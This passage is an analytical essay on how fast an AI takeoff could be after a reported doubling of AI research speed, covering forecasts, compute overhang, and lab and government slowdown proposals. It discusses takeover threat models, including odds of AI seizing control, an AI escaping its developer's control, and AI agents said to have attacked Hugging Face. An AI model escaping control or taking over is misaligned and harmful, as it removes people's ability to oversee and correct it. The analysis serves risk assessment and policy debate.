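This is good evidence against the view that shortages of compute or data would already keep AI's contribution small. We can infer much less from it about a takeoff within weeks, because some limits only matter at higher speeds. For example, a compute shortage that capped research at thirty times its old speed would hardly affect a company working at twice its old speed. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as others disappear, and the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time.

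### From twice as fast to a matter of weeks

An AI that made ten years of progress in four weeks would need a speed-up factor of about 130. Reaching that from a factor of 2 takes about six doublings. METR's uncertainty about the current factor makes little difference, because a company at 1.3 would need between six and seven doublings and a company at 3 would need between five and six.

Rodriguez describes how the time needed for two years of progress could fall from one year to six months, then three months, then six weeks. The last is a speedup of about 17 times, which is very fast but only about halfway to 130 when counted in doublings.

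How long the six doublings would take depends on what makes the factor rise, which nobody has measured. The table gives some possibilities, starting from a factor of 2.

| How the speed-up factor changes | Time until it reaches 128 | Progress made by then, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | Never | Two more every year |
| Doubles every year | 6 years | About 180 |
| Doubles every six months | 3 years | About 90 |
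| Doubles after every two years' worth of progress | 17 months | 12 |

In the second and third rows, AI makes a total of ten years' worth of progress long before it is fast enough to make that much in four weeks. If ten years' worth is enough to produce superintelligence, superintelligence arrives after months or years of visible acceleration, before AI reaches that speed.

The last row is the most favourable to the extreme claim. It assumes that the factor depends only on how good the AI is, and that each doubling of the factor takes the same amount of progress. As in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, each doubling then takes less time than the one before. The first takes almost nine months and the sixth about eight days. Even so, anyone who had read METR's report would have had well over a year's warning. The published data do not show that the factor will rise this way.

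A takeoff with less warning would require the speedup factor to jump. The best argument for a jump is that the last few human tasks delay everything else. If a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, increasing AI's share of the work from 98% to 99.2% raises the factor from 50 to about 130.

But this calculation leaves out compute. If compute supplies two thirds of the research effort, a factor of 130 on the same machines requires about 2.2 million times as much effort from researchers. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is the work of more than two billion people, on computers already in use for other work. Aschenbrenner's already very high estimate started at the equivalent of 100 million researchers. The jump must therefore stop well short of 130 unless the AI is far better than people at getting results out of limited compute.

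The dates of Anthropic's latest models suggest another limit. The three unreleased models finished training one or two months apart, in July, in August or September, and in September or October. At this pace, four weeks would be enough for about one such model, so an AI that improved itself many times within a month would have to do it mostly without training full new models.

### Sudden results in mathematics

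Benchmarks may also miss important changes in what AI can do. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematical tests have not started rising much faster, although mathematicians have seen a sudden change in its abilities. AI has begun to solve famous open problems, including one that had been open for 87 years.

A threshold can explain this. Suppose that an AI gains 5 points a year on some scale of mathematical ability, and that most of the interesting open problems need at least 90 points. At 88 it solves almost none of them, and at 91, a few months later, it solves many, even though its rate of improvement hasn't changed. The range of early aeroplanes also grew gradually until they could cross the Atlantic. There may be a similar jump in results when AI that can run experiments becomes good enough to decide which ones to run.

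This is a good reason not to be reassured by a smooth curve, because it suggests that AI could begin to do important research by itself soon after seeming to be only an assistant. METR says its own estimate may be too low, partly because the AECI tends to understate real effects.

The analogy with mathematics supports the extreme claim less well, because a proof is finished once somebody has checked it, while a new training method still needs experiments and a training run. AI could become a great AI researcher as suddenly as it became a good mathematician, but those experiments and training runs would still take computing time.

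METR also gives a reason to expect the opposite error. The AECI covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at these than at anything else. If so, progress on the index may double in speed while AI's ability to manage a laboratory, negotiate with a government or carry out a long plan in the physical world changes much less. How long a takeover would take depends heavily on such skills, which METR's study did not measure.

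### How forecasters reacted

The report changed the minds of several people who had thought hard about the subject. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Even if Ord's figure of 1.4 is right, Greenblatt's old forecast looks too low.

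Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that an AI company will build superintelligence within the next year, and thinks that AIs would then probably take over. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had earlier put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and the earlier one used its own definition of "powerful AI".

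Mowshowitz was less surprised and changed his views only slightly, because people inside the companies had been warning for some time that progress was accelerating, and he believed them. He noted that a twofold speed-up put Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which the fictional company reaches that point in early 2027. He also wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

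These forecasts are about when superintelligence will arrive, and it could arrive soon without a fast takeoff. If Shlegeris's one-in-three forecast comes true in October 2027, the improvement could still have taken the whole year since METR's measurement, and people could have watched it happen. That would be well within the "months" in the middle claim. Christiano warned in the same month of a high risk of takeover within three years, which is also compatible with a takeoff that lasts many months.

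The forecasts also extrapolate from very few data points. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Two points, 1% in February and 26% in August, are not enough to determine which curve the share will follow. A straight line through them reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve, the usual shape for the spread of a new technology, already passes 90% in early 2027. If the last tasks turn out to be especially hard, the share could instead level off below 100% for years.

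More structured models have also given different results. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple eight-parameter model to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement (Kumari, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). He wants development to go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows, and would combine stronger safeguards with coordinated slowdowns where necessary.

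## Late 2026: whether a later start would make the change slower or safer

The forecasts that followed METR's study mostly give a date for superintelligence. How much that date matters depends on how soon the effects follow.

Suppose an AI crosses the threshold on 1 March 2030. If it controls the world by 22 March, people must finish all their preparations by the end of February, including a reliable way to give AI safe goals, servers that resist theft, and agreements between governments. A regulator who had planned for a threshold in 2032 would have nothing in force before the takeover. If the effects take ten years instead, the same regulator is two years late but still has most of a decade to watch what the AI does, write rules and correct them.

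The start date also affects which company is ahead. Bostrom argued that takeoff could be so short that a small lead is enough to win. If so, the company ahead on 1 March may win outright, even if it was behind in January and would have been behind again by June.

Delay also has a downside. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI produced cures as soon as it was built, each year of delay would hold cures back by a year. But if hospitals need years to change how they work, and can begin before the best AI exists, building that AI a year later may delay treatment by less than a year.

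### The overhang argument

A later start might also make the takeoff faster. Carl Shulman and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg discussed this in a 2010 paper about a world where only the software for human-level AI is missing. If the first such AI needs one of the most expensive computers in the world, there will be very few copies at first, and more will appear only as people build more machines. If there is already an overhang of machines able to run it, whoever finishes the program can run a great many copies the same day.

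Sam Altman used the argument in February 2023, in a statement of OpenAI's plans for AGI. He preferred an early start with a slow takeoff, partly because an early start would leave less of a compute overhang. This was a convenient view for the head of a company trying to build AGI, but it could still be right.

Suppose compute doubles every year and the threshold comes in 2034 instead of 2030. After four doublings, a developer would have 16 times as much compute and could run 1.6 million AI researchers on the first day instead of 100,000. The table shows the consequences under the earlier growth model, assuming that the returns to software research, r, are 2 and that the first doubling of software would have taken 32 days in 2030.

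| | Threshold in 2030 | Threshold in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers on the first day | 100,000 | 1.6 million |
| One large training run, if the work divides perfectly among the machines | 90 days | under 6 days |
| Whole explosion, if output rises in step with the number of AIs | 3½ months | 1 week |
| Whole explosion, if doubling the AIs raises their output by only 41% | 6½ months | 7 weeks |

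In the third row, a four-year delay shortens the takeoff from months to a week. The extra machines would also ease the shortage of compute for experiments, unless useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest models and those models have grown too. A large overhang is therefore one of the better reasons to take a very short takeoff seriously.

But the example keeps the software fixed while the hardware improves, which is unlikely to happen by itself. Developers get much of their progress from larger training runs, so they use new computers as they arrive. With 16 times as much compute, they would probably cross the threshold before 2034 with cruder software. A large overhang builds up only if something holds back AI but not computers. That could be a missing idea, as in Steven Byrnes's forecast of a brain-like algorithm, or a law.

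### What else changes during a delay

A law that held back AI might also slow the growth of compute. Companies order chips because they expect to train and sell better AI, so they would order fewer if they could not train it. If compute doubled only every two years during the four-year delay, the developer would start with 4 times as many copies as in 2030, instead of 16 times. If compute stopped growing, the developer would start with no more copies than in 2030.

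The effect of a later start depends largely on how people slow AI down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, calls compute that an international agreement keeps out of AI development "dry tinder". The group warns that this compute could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It had earlier proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the danger.

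One of the group's proposals for the United States would create a smaller stock of the same kind. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. If the rule lapsed, a company that abandoned its customers and its safety research could multiply that 5% by twenty at once, without any new chips. That is a bigger increase than four years of yearly doubling. The AI Futures Project considers the problem less important for domestic rules, partly because it expects them to last a fairly short time.

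People can also use a delay to make AI safer. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks today's models give researchers far more to learn from, and that an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

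Nobody has measured how much a year of such research reduces the risk, so "greatly" is a judgement. But the reasoning is sensible, and it implies that a year of research is more useful when researchers have advanced models to study. It is also a partial reply to Altman's case for an early start, because even if a delay shortens takeoff, people may be better off facing a shorter takeoff with a method that works than a longer one without it.

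A later start could make a takeover faster, because people might already have built the robots the AI needs. In several takeover scenarios, the AI needs years to build enough robots to replace its human workers. Suppose it needs 16 million robots, and the world has one million in 2030, a number that doubles every year. An AI that arrives in 2030 has to wait four years for enough robots, while one that arrives in 2034 finds them already at work. Automated factories and weapons would shorten a takeover in the same way. But people would also have had four more years to secure these machines and learn from accidents with them, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

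### The call to slow down

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time" and wrote that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. He said AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

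Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He did not propose that they stop training.

The economics writer Noah Smith objects on his blog, Noahpinion, that slowing AI progress achieves little if an intelligence explosion is possible. Halving the pace of progress would delay the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He also expects safety research to fall behind as soon as the explosion starts, because the superintelligent AI would then choose its own goals.

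Smith's dates are reasonable and not far from what Amodei hopes for. Both men think that slowing down would gain a few years at most, but they disagree about what people could do in that time. Smith's objection is strongest if takeoff lasts weeks and nobody can make AI safe beforehand, because the extra years would then only postpone the same disaster.

Smith's argument is weaker if people can also slow the takeoff. If AI would take eighteen months at full speed to get from the threshold to superintelligence, halving the pace would give people three years to watch and respond. Smith also assumes that the threshold is a fixed level of ability that AI is bound to reach. In Burtsev's model, the threshold depends on how much of each improvement a company passes on to the next round of research, so rules about that research could move it.

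Smith also questions why an explosion should be the main worry. AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems in about three years, and nobody called that an intelligence explosion. If ordinary progress can make AI better than humans in most fields within a few more years, people face many of the same dangers without AI crossing any threshold. This is a fair point about AI's dangers in general, but a change that takes years would leave more time to correct mistakes than one that takes weeks.

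### Slowing now in order to stop later

Christiano thinks people should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later. He guesses that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%. He hopes the real figure is much lower, and says that none of his numbers are based on a quantitative model.

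He argues that a company that realised partway through an explosion that it was losing control would want to stop, but that stopping might not help if its security were weak. Somebody could steal the model, or the methods for building it, and carry on. Mowshowitz adds that the company would then be level with a rival even less able to proceed safely, and could no longer risk waiting. He thinks nobody could protect a model that runs on a large share of the world's cloud computers against a determined state.

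Suppose an American company is eight months ahead of its nearest foreign rival and wants to spend six of those months on safety work. With good security, it finishes the work still two months ahead. If the rival steals the model on the first day, the lead disappears, and each month of safety work puts the company further behind. A company that slows down early to improve its security may therefore have more time for safety work later, when the AI is more dangerous.

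Christiano's advice is useful even if the extreme claim is false. He gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. In a year, a company could still notice trouble and respond. If takeoff lasted only three weeks, it might be over before the company's board met. Measures to slow such a takeoff would have to work automatically, or people would have to use them before the threshold.

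The AI Futures Project also prefers to save most of the slowdown for late in the takeoff, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI can help most with safety research. A fixed limit on research compute would add most of its time earlier, while AI is still fairly weak. The group is confident that aggressive slowing should begin once AI can fully automate programming. Its members' median dates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to begin now. Waiting is risky because governments may change their minds, or may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has passed a more dangerous one. Starting early would also give officials practice.

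### How much time one country can buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that American AI is four to eight months ahead of Chinese AI. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. One country acting alone can therefore gain roughly a year. An international agreement could gain several years or even decades, but it could also leave much more unused compute available if the agreement broke down.

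To illustrate what a domestic slowdown might achieve, the group supposes that takeoff at full speed carries a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover. Strict limits on risk might reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Those limits would allow each company about a 1% risk per month, which the group still calls enormously high compared with the standards for aircraft. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why the people who most fear takeover do not regard a year's delay as a solution.

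### Speed limits on self-improvement

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. They would also have to accept tests and embedded evaluators, and regulators could block dangerous models. Amodei prefers limits based on ability to limits on compute. Ability-based limits target the danger more directly, but they would let compute keep accumulating while a model was on hold.

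The principle most relevant to takeover within weeks is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter rule, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier.

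| Rule | Wait before a model may help to build the next | Ten such waits in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | 14 days | 20 weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 20 months to 2½ years |
| AI Futures Project | About 9 months | 7½ years |

Even the shortest wait allows only one new generation in three weeks. A company that followed any of these rules could not build a long series of ever-better models within a month, however much compute it had. The AI Futures Project points out that its rule is most restrictive when self-improvement is fastest, so people who doubt that a fast takeoff is possible have less reason to oppose it.

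The rules have gaps. An AI could still improve without a new model during the wait, by getting better tools or building on stored work. Safety research often makes AI more capable too, so a company could do much of the forbidden work under the exemption. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would not observe a waiting period.

### What laboratories had done by December

Anthropic also announced on 30 November that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes Amodei calling the delay "substantial". He explained that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. He still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

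If Anthropic is improving its models at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated, six weeks of its research now produces as much progress as about twelve weeks did before. The delay sets Anthropic back by less than that, because smaller-scale research continues, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains. The findings from that research can be used in the larger run in January, so some of the lost progress may arrive all at once. The overhang argument is about the same effect on a larger scale.

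Anthropic put resources into safety during the delay. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and related work, that more than 100 others would follow, and that the company found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Christiano has this kind of preparation in mind, but the number of fixes does not show whether a foreign intelligence service could still steal a model.

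The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the company is the only source for both the old date and the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its filing for its share sale in October. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move the training run, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The objection therefore counts more against a general system of voluntary pauses than against this announcement.

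Embedded evaluators could check whether companies keep such promises. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to use them in September, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Under such a pause, Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first would no longer apply, and his case for building it would depend on its benefits and his belief that people can build it safely.

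A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. Such a limit would end the takeoff early rather than slow it down. To enforce it, regulators would need a reliable test of above-human ability, and nobody has one yet.

### What governments had done

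The companies have increasingly asked governments to decide. In June, OpenAI argued that no single laboratory should set the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown (Business Standard, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Amodei's September plan also included a possible "speed limit" on self-improvement as part of global talks (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

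President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September because he feared losing ground to China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that voluntary restraint can replace government action, and compares the AI race to Boeing's attempt to catch up with Airbus. Under that pressure, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. The comparison is apt because a company that slows down alone bears the full commercial cost, while its rivals share the benefit.

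The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Amodei published his principles as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress in January 2027. Anthropic plans to begin its delayed training run that same month, so any law the new Congress passed would probably come too late to affect it.
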